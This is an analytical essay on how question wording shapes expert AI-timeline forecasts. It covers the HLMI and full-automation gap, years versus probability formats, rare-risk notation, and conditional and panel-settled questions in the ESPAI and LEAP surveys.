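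If the whole gap arose because respondents answered about adoption instead of feasibility, it would equal their estimate of how long adoption takes. In 2023, that would have meant employers still hiring people for some jobs 69 years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. Laws or customers' preferences might protect a few occupations for that long. But the answers about single jobs suggest that respondents were thinking of feasibility a few questions earlier. In 2016 they put the automation of truck driving 10 to 13 years away in all three regions, which would be remarkably fast if they meant the replacement of every driver. They would have had to switch from feasibility to adoption at the final question. That question's name could have prompted the switch, but the switch wouldn't explain the late dates they gave for automating the work of AI researchers.

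### Could disrupted science explain the gap?

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without disruption. The FAOL respondents could therefore allow for a disruption, which would make their date later. We can calculate how likely they would have to think a disruption is for this difference to explain the whole gap between the two dates.

Let $U$ stand for undisrupted science up to 2051. Then

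$$P(\text{FAOL by }2051)\ \ge\ P(\text{FAOL by }2051\mid U)\,P(U)\ \ge\ P(\text{HLMI by }2047\mid U)\,P(U)$$

The vertical bar means "assuming". The left-hand inequality holds because reaching FAOL without a disruption is only one of the ways to reach it. The right-hand one holds because HLMI brings FAOL with it, and four extra years can only add to the probability. With the 2023 figures this becomes

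$$0.2\ \ge\ 0.5\times P(U),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(U)\le 0.4$$

On this explanation, the researchers would give science at most a 40% chance of continuing undisrupted until the middle of the century. The calculation has five premises:

- A world with HLMI is also a world with FAOL.
- HLMI respondents really assumed undisrupted science, and FAOL respondents really allowed for disruption.
- The two random groups hold the same beliefs on average.
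- No other difference between the two versions affected the answers.
- The group's average answers behave like the beliefs of one coherent person.

The last premise is only an approximation. Suppose half of the researchers are certain of HLMI by 2047 if science continues, but think there is only a 40% chance that it will. The other half rule out HLMI by then and are certain that science will continue. Their average probabilities are 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, as in the survey, but 70% for undisrupted science. The 40% limit actually applies to an average that gives more weight to the people who expect HLMI early.

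Even so, it would be startling if researchers saw a 60% chance of a major disruption within three decades, and the raw answers make this explanation even harder to accept. The mean chance within 10 years was 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI. By the same calculation, the chance of undisrupted science is at most 33%, so researchers would have to put the odds of a major disruption within a decade at two to one or higher. It is hard to believe that they expected this and still gave the dates they did for everything else.

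The assumption could still account for a small part of the gap. If researchers saw a 10% chance of disruption by 2051, they should have given FAOL at least a 45% chance by then, instead of 20%. That would still leave 25 percentage points of the gap unexplained.

### Unstable opinions, or opinions about two events

The gap can be read in two very different ways. One is that researchers have no stable opinion about when machines will surpass people at everything, and make up an answer when surveyed. Adamczewski is willing to pool the two questions because he regards them as versions of one question, and he notes that a purist might call expert opinion on it "undefined or unstable". Grace and colleagues count such large effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. This reading is plausible because only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 reported having thought extensively about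 the timing of smarter-than-human AI. The others may know their own area of machine learning very well without ever having considered when the last job could be automated.

The other reading is that researchers hold reasonably stable opinions about two events, because "every task" and "all occupations" mean different things to them. Each date agrees with the answers to the most similar questions. The HLMI date falls among those for the hardest tasks, and it roughly matches a separate estimate that Grace and colleagues derived from progress in respondents' own areas of AI. They asked what fraction of the way to human-level performance each area had covered since the respondent began working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The late FAOL date fits the late dates for the occupation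 of AI researcher.

Adamczewski's analysis also shows that the individual FAOL forecasts for the years 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The forecasts for HLMI never split so sharply. The split could arise because some people took FAOL to be much the same as HLMI while others took it to be a far more distant social change, or because everybody understood the question and disagreed strongly.

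The gap has appeared in all four rounds, but this doesn't favor either reading. A stable difference between the two events would produce a gap every time, and so would a bias from the wording that affects each round's respondents in the same way.

The evidence somewhat favors the reading that respondents pictured two different events, mainly because of their forecasts for the AI researcher's job. They put that one job at 80 years or more and "every task" at 45, and it seems unlikely that they had the same event in mind for both. But both readings can be partly true, since people with few settled views about the distant future are especially likely to be influenced by a word like "task".

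How to use the two dates depends on which reading is right. If opinions are unstable, neither 2042 nor 2098 should be treated as the researchers' forecast, and the gap between them roughly measures how little the survey can determine. If the questions bring different events to mind, readers should use the date for the event that matters to them. Someone planning for the end of paid work would use the FAOL date. Most readers see only the earlier date, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

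### An experiment that would separate them

A more detailed split sample could measure the effect of each part of the wording. Researchers would independently vary whether the question is about tasks or occupations, whether it assumes undisrupted science, and whether questions about particular jobs come first, which gives eight versions. Each comparison would divide the whole sample in half, so every respondent would help to measure all three effects. With 1,600 respondents, about as many as in the 2024 round, and a question about the chance within 20 years, each comparison would have 800 people on either side and a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The whole gap at 20 years was 22 points in 2023, so an effect that accounted for a third of it would be clearly detectable.

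The eight versions would still not show whether people think of different events when they read "task" and "occupation". To test this, researchers could ask the same people both questions in random order, then show them their two answers next to the argument that machines able to do every task can do every job. Respondents could revise either date, or keep both and describe an occupation that would still need people after HLMI. People who had opinions about two separate events would mostly keep both dates and be able to say what a job has that its tasks lack. Those without a stable opinion would mostly revise one date, and which one would probably depend on which question they saw first.

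Another random group could answer the usual HLMI question with an added sentence saying that every occupation counts as a task. If their date moved from the 2040s to near the end of the century, a narrow reading of "task" would be the main cause of the gap. If it stayed in the 2040s while the FAOL group still answered 2098, respondents would be giving incompatible dates for achievements the survey had explicitly equated.

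## Checking whether experts were asked for years, percentages or odds

ESPAI asks half its respondents how likely HLMI or FAOL is by given years (fixed-years) and the other half when it will reach given probabilities (fixed-probabilities). Both halves read the same definition, so a difference between their answers is a wording effect.

### Two ways to read one curve

Someone with settled beliefs about HLMI has, in effect, a probability curve in mind. In the fixed-years format they start from a year $t$ and read off the height of the curve, $p$. In the fixed-probabilities format they start from the height and read off the year:

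$$F(t)=p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t=F^{-1}(p)$$

Here $F^{-1}(p)$ is the year in which the curve reaches $p$. Ana, the invented respondent whose curve reaches 50% after 10 years, answers 50%, 75% and 97% when asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. If she were asked instead when the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, she would answer 1.5, 10 and 33 years. All these points lie on one curve, so either format should give researchers the same forecast.

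People's beliefs may not follow a gamma curve, so fitting one to a different set of points can give a slightly different result even when a person's answers are consistent. Any difference between the formats is therefore worth checking in the raw answers.

### The difference in 2023

In the 2023 round, 875 people estimated when HLMI would arrive in the fixed-probabilities format, and 837 from the same population did so in the fixed-years format in the same month. When Grace and colleagues drew a separate mean curve for each group, the fixed-probabilities curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years curve after 34, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups in nearly equal numbers, so using only one format would have made it seven years earlier or ten years later.

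Adamczewski shows the effect in the raw answers to the question of when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. AI Impacts had assigned respondents to the two formats at random. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance for 2043, so about half of that group saw at least an even chance by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 85th-percentile respondent named 2043 as the 50% date, so about 85% of that group saw at least an even chance by then. These shares are comparable because a coherent respondent who gives at least 50% for 2043 must have a 50% date no later than 2043. The answers also differ for later dates. The median fixed-years answer for 2073 was 90%, while even the 85th-percentile respondent in the other format gave a 90% date well before 2073.

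Medians allow the same check for HLMI and FAOL. If the median answer for 40 years ahead is 50%, about half of the respondents give at least a 50% chance within 40 years, so the median date for a 50% chance should also be 40 years away. This doesn't hold for means. The table uses the points in Adamczewski's tabulation where the two formats can be compared directly.

| Median answer, 2023 | Years, fixed-probabilities format | Years, fixed-years format |
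|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | 10 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 20 | 40 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 40 | 50 |

For HLMI, the fixed-years respondents put the same probability twice as far in the future. The factor is so exact because people like round numbers, but the fitted curves give the same ratio, with 17 and 34 years. The gap is proportionally smaller for FAOL. There is no second FAOL row because the median fixed-years answer was only 10% at 50 years, the last date offered.

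### Do other surveys agree?

Grace and colleagues also found later forecasts from the fixed-years format in 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues found the same direction in 2019, but they misstate the size. They write that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. Their analysis uses the logarithm of the number of years, and the coefficient for the format is −0.570. To turn this back into years, one calculates

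$$e^{-0.570}\approx 0.57$$

so the fixed-probabilities forecasts were 57% *as long* as the others, or 43% shorter. The standard error of 0.195 gives a range of about 17% to 61% shorter, which includes the halving seen in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing this result to add that it wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested. That correction reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect when testing many variables. It matters less here than it would for citation counts, for example, because the 2016 survey had already found the effect and because respondents received their question format at random.

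Readers can't tell from the 2024 round's 2042 date whether question format still affects the answers, because ESPAI's headline dates combine answers from the different formats. I would be surprised if the effect had vanished, but readers would need a separate curve for each format to check.

The format can affect whether opinion seems to have changed. Among the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. When Zhang and colleagues tested the formats separately, the fixed-years answers had shifted by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while the fixed-probabilities answers showed no sign of a shift (p = 0.86). With so few people this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to describe the move to 2076 as a change of mind by the whole group.

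### Possible causes

Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research, and none of these surveys directly tested a possible cause. The psychology of judgment suggests several, and the published answers allow some indirect checks.

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. In most ESPAI questions, the fixed-years format shows respondents 10, 20 and 50 years, which might suggest that the event belongs in that range. This would make forecasts later for an event they would otherwise expect in five years. But it should make the FAOL forecast earlier, because respondents who saw no dates put its 50% point 70 years away. The fixed-years forecast for FAOL was later, so anchoring can't fully explain the gap between the formats. It could still explain why the gap is smaller for FAOL than for HLMI.

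A proper test of whether the dates offered affect the answers would give different dates to random groups. Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) see 40 years where others see 50, but this isn't such a test because all HLMI respondents see 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it for consistency.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a test by accident. For narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, the 2016 survey had offered 10, 20 and 50 years, but their 2019 survey offered 1, 5 and 10. The forecasts came earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys, and the date for the novel moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change for the novel, which is plausible, but anchoring on nearer dates would also produce earlier forecasts. Among the people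 they recontacted, those in the fixed-probabilities format saw no dates in either year, and their milestone forecasts became later (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence that the new dates contributed to the earlier forecasts. The group was small, and the event had changed too. In 2016 a milestone only had to be feasible, whereas in 2019 somebody had to achieve it and make it public, which should take longer.

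An anchor can be a scenario as well as a date. The Forecasting Research Institute built one of LEAP's 2025 questions around three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slowest, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that starting from so much progress may pull every answer upwards. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists had to consider which scenario matched best, so the slowest one covered anything slower, and that some people thought it had already come true. Both points are fair, but measuring the anchor's effect would take at least two versions of the question, as the critic pointed out.

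Another possible cause, a reluctance to give extreme probabilities, looks weak. If people avoided numbers near 0% and 100%, their fixed-years answers would be too high for near dates and too low for distant ones, so the curve would start too early and finish too late. The HLMI medians don't fit this pattern, because the fixed-years format already gave a later date at 10%. Many respondents also gave extreme answers. The median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, and more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople in 2073 answered 100%.

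Some respondents may have misunderstood the percentages. Suppose somebody expects a 20% chance of HLMI in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% after that. They should answer 20% for 10 years and 50% for 20 years. If they treat the three boxes as shares of a whole, they write 20%, 30% and 50%, and the researchers place their 50% date 40 or 50 years away instead of 20. Grace and colleagues looked for this mistake. They removed 555 answers because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. They removed another 117 that added up to 100% and came from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Together these were under 4% of all the answers to timing questions. Some mistaken answers surely remain, since 20%, 30% and 50% also looks like a coherent set of cumulative probabilities, but there would have to be a great many of them to double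 the estimated time to HLMI.

The fixed-probabilities format may also lead people to assume that the event will happen, because it asks for the year by which it has a 90% chance of happening. Respondents could write "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, so at most about one person in 200 wrote "never". Perhaps hardly anyone doubts that HLMI will come eventually, or perhaps people with doubts felt obliged to enter a number. But this effect should mainly change the 90% answers, and answers differ between the formats by just as large a proportion at 10%.

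The explanation that best fits the direction of the difference is another form of anchoring, in which people start from the present and don't move far enough from it. Someone asked for a number of years starts from now and stops too soon, which makes the date early. Someone asked for a percentage starts from 0%, because the event hasn't happened yet, and also stops too soon, which makes the date late. Researchers could test this by asking a random group for the chance that HLMI will *not* have happened within 20 years. If people start from 0% there too, the implied date should be earlier than in the usual fixed-years format.

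### Five percent or one in 15 million

All the formats so far let respondents use ordinary percentages. For rare events, a different notation may matter far more. Karger and colleagues' 2023 report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament includes an experiment with members of the public, all college graduates, rather than with the tournament's experts. According to the forum post on LEAP, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Others first saw the chances of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. The ratio is

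$$\frac{0.05}{1/15{,}000{,}000}=750{,}000$$

or almost six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Grace and colleagues describe the estimates as being about existential risk from AI, whereas the post describes them as being about extinction in general. The size of the effect is the same in both accounts.

The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the examples and the answer format changed together. The format makes tiny probabilities easier to write, as 1 in 15 million instead of 0.0000067%. The examples may act as anchors. A person who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning now has to choose an X above 300,000, and the median X was 50 times that. Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would separate the two effects, with each format tested both with and without examples.

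If AI researchers reacted the same way, ESPAI's median of 5% or 10% for human extinction or a similar disaster from AI would mean little. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that this is unlikely to be a big issue, for four reasons.

Rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't explain the gap in Karger and colleagues' experiment, where members of the public answered 5% with one prompt and similar people answered 1 in 15 million with another. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. People may use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", without having any smaller number in mind.

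Grace also points to the rest of the answers. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if these were all confused attempts to express a tiny probability. ESPAI had three versions of the extinction question in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 51% for one version, 47% for another and 41% for the third. If everyone who answered 5% or less really meant almost zero, the median for the first version would still be at least 10%, but the other two could fall to almost zero. The high answers therefore protect only one of the three medians, and only if respondents meant the numbers they gave. The experiment casts some doubt on that, because at least half of its percentage group must have answered 5% or more.

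Her next reason is that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and it is extreme and surprising. She adds that even if it is real, the lower numbers may not be more reliable. Both points are sound, and a single result this large calls for caution until somebody repeats it, but they don't settle the matter in favor of 5%. Grace and colleagues write that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, although training in AI and mathematics may make them less susceptible.

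Finally, Grace argues that if comparisons of this kind had a lasting effect, people who think about AI risk for longer would come across other rare events and lower their estimates. In the survey, however, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the matter gave a higher median on the extinction questions (9%) than those who had thought little (5%). This is the most relevant evidence of the four because it comes from the researchers themselves, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worried people are also more likely to spend time on the subject. Their data on a related question are also hard to reconcile. In one table, 71% of the respondents who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, which means the group's median must be above 10%, but another table puts the median for those who had thought more at 5%.

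Grace's reply makes it unlikely that most researchers who wrote 5% were rounding up from a millionth, but it doesn't show that they would still answer about 1 in 20 after reading about lightning. The effect is probably smaller among people who work with probabilities every day, but measuring how much smaller would require a split sample of AI researchers. The LEAP author who replied to the forum post thinks the experiment shows a problem with measuring low probabilities rather than with question wording in general, and says that LEAP includes its own tests of how question format affects answers.

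### Comparing surveys with different formats

Before comparing two forecasts, a reader should check the questionnaire or appendix to see what respondents entered. A sentence such as "researchers see a 50% chance by 2047" could be based on answers given as years, answers given as percentages, or a mixture of both.

If the results are available by format, the next step is to compare answers given in the same format. A survey that asked only for years is best compared with ESPAI's 2040 date for HLMI in the 2023 round, and one that asked only for percentages with the 2057 date. Changes over time should also be measured within one format. When Grace and colleagues tested whether the HLMI date had moved between 2022 and 2023, they used only the fixed-probabilities answers and found that the 50% date had come about 12 years closer.

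Often only the pooled date is available, such as 2042 for the 2024 round. In 2023, the two formats gave 17 and 34 years, and the pooled figure was 24. If the proportions were the same in 2024, the 18 years to HLMI would become about 13 in one format and 25 or 26 in the other, or roughly 2037 and 2050. The proportions may have changed, but the calculation gives a sense of scale. LEAP's median date for AGI is only eight years later than ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, so a difference in format alone could produce that gap. Neither format should be preferred unless it has proved more accurate, so without separate results, the uncertainty about what researchers expect should include the whole range.

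Small probabilities need the same treatment, although the range is harder to quantify. Converting "1 in X" answers into percentages doesn't undo the effect of how the question was asked, even though it makes them look comparable with answers given as percentages. It is better to report each median with its answer format and any examples that respondents saw. Where a survey used only percentages, as ESPAI did for extinction, the uncertainty extends below the published median by an amount that can't be determined from the survey.

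## Reading conditional forecasts and questions that a panel will settle

LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI is a conditional forecast. In the April and May 2026 wave, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists (in short, a product that outdoes most professionals at non-physical work). They then estimated when this will happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen before 2100. On that assumption, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance.

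The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* states the assumption next to the figures but omits it from the heading above them, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Anyone who reads only the heading will conclude that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but their answers imply about 40%.

### Removing the assumption

A conditional forecast becomes an ordinary one when we multiply it by the probability of its condition. For any year $t$ before 2100,

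$$P(\text{agreement by }t)=P(\text{agreement before }2100)\times P(\text{agreement by }t\mid\text{agreement before }2100)$$

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

To find the ordinary 50% date, we need the year in which the conditional chance reaches

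$$\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.625$$

or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the year lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between the two points puts it at about 2057. There is no ordinary 90% date this century, because the probability never rises above 80%. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their 50% date moves later too.

This widens the gap between LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI from eight years to about 15, because ESPAI's respondents did not have to assume that HLMI will arrive. ESPAI's date does assume that science continues undisrupted, but AI Impacts didn't ask how likely that is, so nobody can do the same multiplication for 2042.

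Making a forecast conditional on the event happening can also make a change of opinion look like its opposite. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and another 40% chance of arriving between then and 2100. Her median date, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, is 2050. She then decides that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, it probably never will, and cuts the second figure to 10%. Her total falls from 80% to 50%, but four-fifths of that total is now for arrival by 2050, so her conditional median moves earlier. A reader who saw only the date would think she had become more confident that AGI will arrive.

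Other conditions describe a scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups about the US economy, first with no assumption and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, experts expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. This forecast applies only to the rapid scenario, so it would be wrong to report simply that experts expect AI to eliminate 10 million jobs. The survey also asked every respondent how likely each scenario was, so readers can judge how much weight to give the conditional answers.

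### Why multiplying medians is only approximate

The 40% figure comes from two medians, and the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Here are two invented panels of three people.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel 1:** Dev | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Ella | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Finn | 50% | 30% | 15% |
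| Median | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| **Panel 2:** Dev | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Ella | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Finn | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Both panels would publish the same two medians as LEAP. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, which is right for the first panel but 13 points too high for the second. Other combinations can put the true median above 40%.

The multiplication is exact in the first panel because its members rank in the same order on both questions, so those who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. Real experts' answers probably show a similar pattern, since optimism about AI should affect both, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. The institute has both answers from each panelist and could calculate the exact figure by multiplying each person's two answers and then taking the median of the results.

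### Letting people settle the question

Without the assumption, the forecast is about agreement among panelists, which is a different event from the arrival of AGI. Forecasters use panel-settled questions when they don't expect anyone to measure the outcome directly. Nobody is likely to test an AI on 90% of the useful tasks in every office occupation, so the institute will rely on the panel's judgment. One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament relied on a single judge, Nick Bostrom. Participants forecast the chance that he would affirm that AGI exists.

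*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how LEAP settles its questions. It uses official data or independent research where it can, such as US employment figures for a question about jobs. Where such data will be missing, the panelists give their best estimate of the true value when the date arrives. Some questions combine the two. For AI to count as having "substantially assisted" in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, the Clay Mathematics Institute would first have to report a solution. A majority of five mathematicians would then have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

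The main reason for all this is that LEAP pays prizes for accuracy, and it can only award them if every question eventually has an answer. For a question on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of electricity or the printing press, the institute judged that any answer would be too subjective, so it offered prizes for the best explanations instead.

The price of a scorable question is that respondents have to forecast other people's opinions as well as events. Let $T$ mean that the event has really happened, and $Y$ that the panel says it has. Then

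$$P(Y)=P(T)\,P(Y\mid T)+P(\text{not }T)\,P(Y\mid \text{not }T)$$

If the panel is certain to get it right, the two probabilities are equal. Otherwise they usually differ. Suppose that an expert thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whichever way the truth turns out. If she is 87.5% sure that AGI will arrive before 2100, her answer to the panel question should be

$$0.875\times0.9+0.125\times0.1=0.80$$

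So the median expert who answers 80% might think AGI itself is more likely than that, or less likely if they expect the panel to call something AGI too readily. Dates can shift in the same way, because a cautious majority on the panel might take years to accept that a system meets the criteria, while an enthusiastic one might accept a system that falls short of them.

The outcome also depends on who is on the panel, and nobody knows who that will be in 2050. A summary posted below *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of November 2025, describes monthly waves through 2028. For a question due in 2030, the institute promised to recruit a substitute panel if necessary, with 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, which was how it described LEAP to respondents at the time. In the announcement, 76 of the 339 experts were computer scientists and 68 were economists, or 22% and 20%.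 The difference in mix probably matters little, because Murphy and colleagues found hardly any systematic differences between the fields.

### How 23% of panelists became a 23% chance

That question for 2030 led to a public dispute. In the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" scenario, it is an effective collaborator that can tackle almost any freelance software job of up to five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it can surpass the best human minds, write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists in December 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for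 moderate.

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of a world that most closely resembles the rapid scenario. In the announcement, the institute dropped "most closely" and shortened this to a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected to both in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post published four days after the report and later extended. The omission matters because a world can resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without containing everything in it. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, accepted this point within days.

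Bouchard also points out that someone who forecasts that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario is forecasting a vote share. One person may be 51% sure of that share and another 99% sure, but both will write 30%. Bouchard compares this with elections, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

She also imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. They will nearly all agree, so somebody who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, and somebody who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%. This is right if people report the outcome they consider most likely. But it isn't the only sensible way to answer. Someone who reports the *average* share over all possible outcomes would say

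$$0.51\times100\%+0.49\times0\%=51\%$$

which is exactly her probability of an eruption. The average is also the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule for estimates of this kind, which penalizes the square of the error. A vote share can therefore equal a probability, but only if respondents average over the possible outcomes *and* expect the panel to be unanimous and right.

Nobody should expect unanimity about the level of AI progress. Suppose that a panelist answers with an average share $s$. Let $a$ be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if she herself would call progress rapid, and $b$ the share she expects to choose it if she would not. Her own probability of rapid progress is then

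$$p=\frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

With $s=23\%$, different expectations about her colleagues give very different results.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

A panelist could even rule out rapid progress and still answer 23%, because she expects almost a quarter of her colleagues to interpret "rapid" loosely. This is plausible, since some people thought the slow scenario had already come true, while Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI.

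### What the respondents thought they were answering

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), found a third quantity in the report. In a footnote, Murphy and colleagues said the question was about the probability that LEAP panelists will choose each scenario. The natural reading is the chance that a scenario will get the most votes, which differs from both a panelist's own probability and the expected vote share. If someone is certain that "rapid" will get 40% of the votes, "moderate" 35% and "slow" 25%, they should give "rapid" a 100% chance of coming first, though its share is only 40%.

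In titotal's example, an expert believes that rapid progress is 23% likely. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely to if it is not, which gives a 36% chance overall that the panel chooses "rapid". If she instead expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, her mean estimate of the share is also about 36%, but her median is 20%, because she thinks slower progress is more likely. The same belief about progress can therefore lead her to answer 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how she interprets the question and whether she reports a mean or a median.

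As titotal points out, if the researchers confused these quantities when writing their report, respondents probably did too. The scenarios run to three and a half pages, and the questionnaire doesn't repeat the question after them. The superforecaster David Mathers, one of the respondents, later said that he had misread the question. Murphy and colleagues had already excluded another question about the use of AI in classrooms because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

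The institute defended the design. Murphy argued that a forecast of the panel's judgment draws on the wisdom of crowds and lets the institute reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, the report's senior author, gave the example of Bob, who will insist that progress is rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that researchers learn more from Bob's forecast of what his peers will say than from his own verdict, and that they can score the forecast. He also argued that the error has little effect on the report's five main findings, since each has other support.

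Karger is right about the main findings. The finding closest to this question, that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, also draws on forecasts of employment and mathematics. His case for the question is weaker, because a single number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. As titotal replies, an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random between two options.

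By early December 2025, the institute had changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, and the institute deserves credit for the change. But new wording can't show which question each respondent had in mind, so the number is still hard to interpret. The corrected announcement also still uses the number as evidence that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do. That assumes a forecast of the panel's votes shows what experts believe about AI progress, which the critics dispute. An automated summary below the announcement still describes the forecast as "only a 23% chance" of very rapid progress.

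The charge of misreporting is therefore correct, although nobody can tell whether experts' real probability of rapid progress was higher or lower than 23%. To fix this, titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid. The institute can score the second answer in 2030. The third is harder to score because its condition depends on each respondent's own verdict on whether progress was rapid.

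The institute has since shown that asking respondents directly for their own probabilities is practical. Karger and colleagues did so in a 2026 study with very similar scenarios, and the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress combined. LEAP's experts had forecast that those two scenarios would get 72% of the panel's votes. The 11-point difference can't measure the effect of the question, because the respondents and dates also differ, but it shows that the two kinds of answer should be labelled differently.

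### Whether the three scenarios pushed the answers up

Correcting the report doesn't address Bouchard's original complaint that the slow scenario is ambitious enough to act as an anchor. Murphy replies that "best match" lets that scenario cover anything slower, which does give every possible future a place on the list. But people can understand the instruction perfectly and still be influenced by the examples.

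Some parts of the slow scenario are more ambitious than others. Bouchard compares its household robots with a Metaculus forecast that a "reliable and general household robot" will not arrive until mid-2032. But the scenario's robots are slower than most people and need occasional help, which is a lower standard than "reliable and general", so the scenario's date may be compatible with the forecast.

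The software part of the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the eight-hour freelance jobs, looks modest by comparison. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of at least eight hours, as measured by the research organization METR. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. That success rate is harder to reach than the scenario's, and the question was asked without the three scenarios. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the answer suggests that this part of the slow scenario was not far above what experts would have expected anyway.

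Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, made a similar but more general argument. He said other LEAP questions allow very low forecasts, so answers strongly distorted by the scenarios should conflict with the rest of the survey, and he saw no conflict. Bouchard correctly replied that nobody can measure the effect of wording from one version of a question. A consistency check could reveal a very large distortion but not a moderate one, especially when the other questions measure different things.

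Anchoring is therefore plausible but unproven. The institute could test it by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves after 2025. If the original list had no effect, "barely improves" and "slow" should together receive about the 28% that "slow" received alone. A much higher total would mean that the list matters, but not necessarily that the longer list is better, because people who divide 100% among several options tend to give each of them something.

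Even without any anchoring, the 28% for "slow" can't show how many panelists expect a plateau, because one who expected dishwasher-loading robots and one who expected complete stagnation would both have chosen "slow". Yet in their summary, Murphy and colleagues first described the figure as the chance that progress will "plateau at close-to-current levels".

### Putting the result in a sentence

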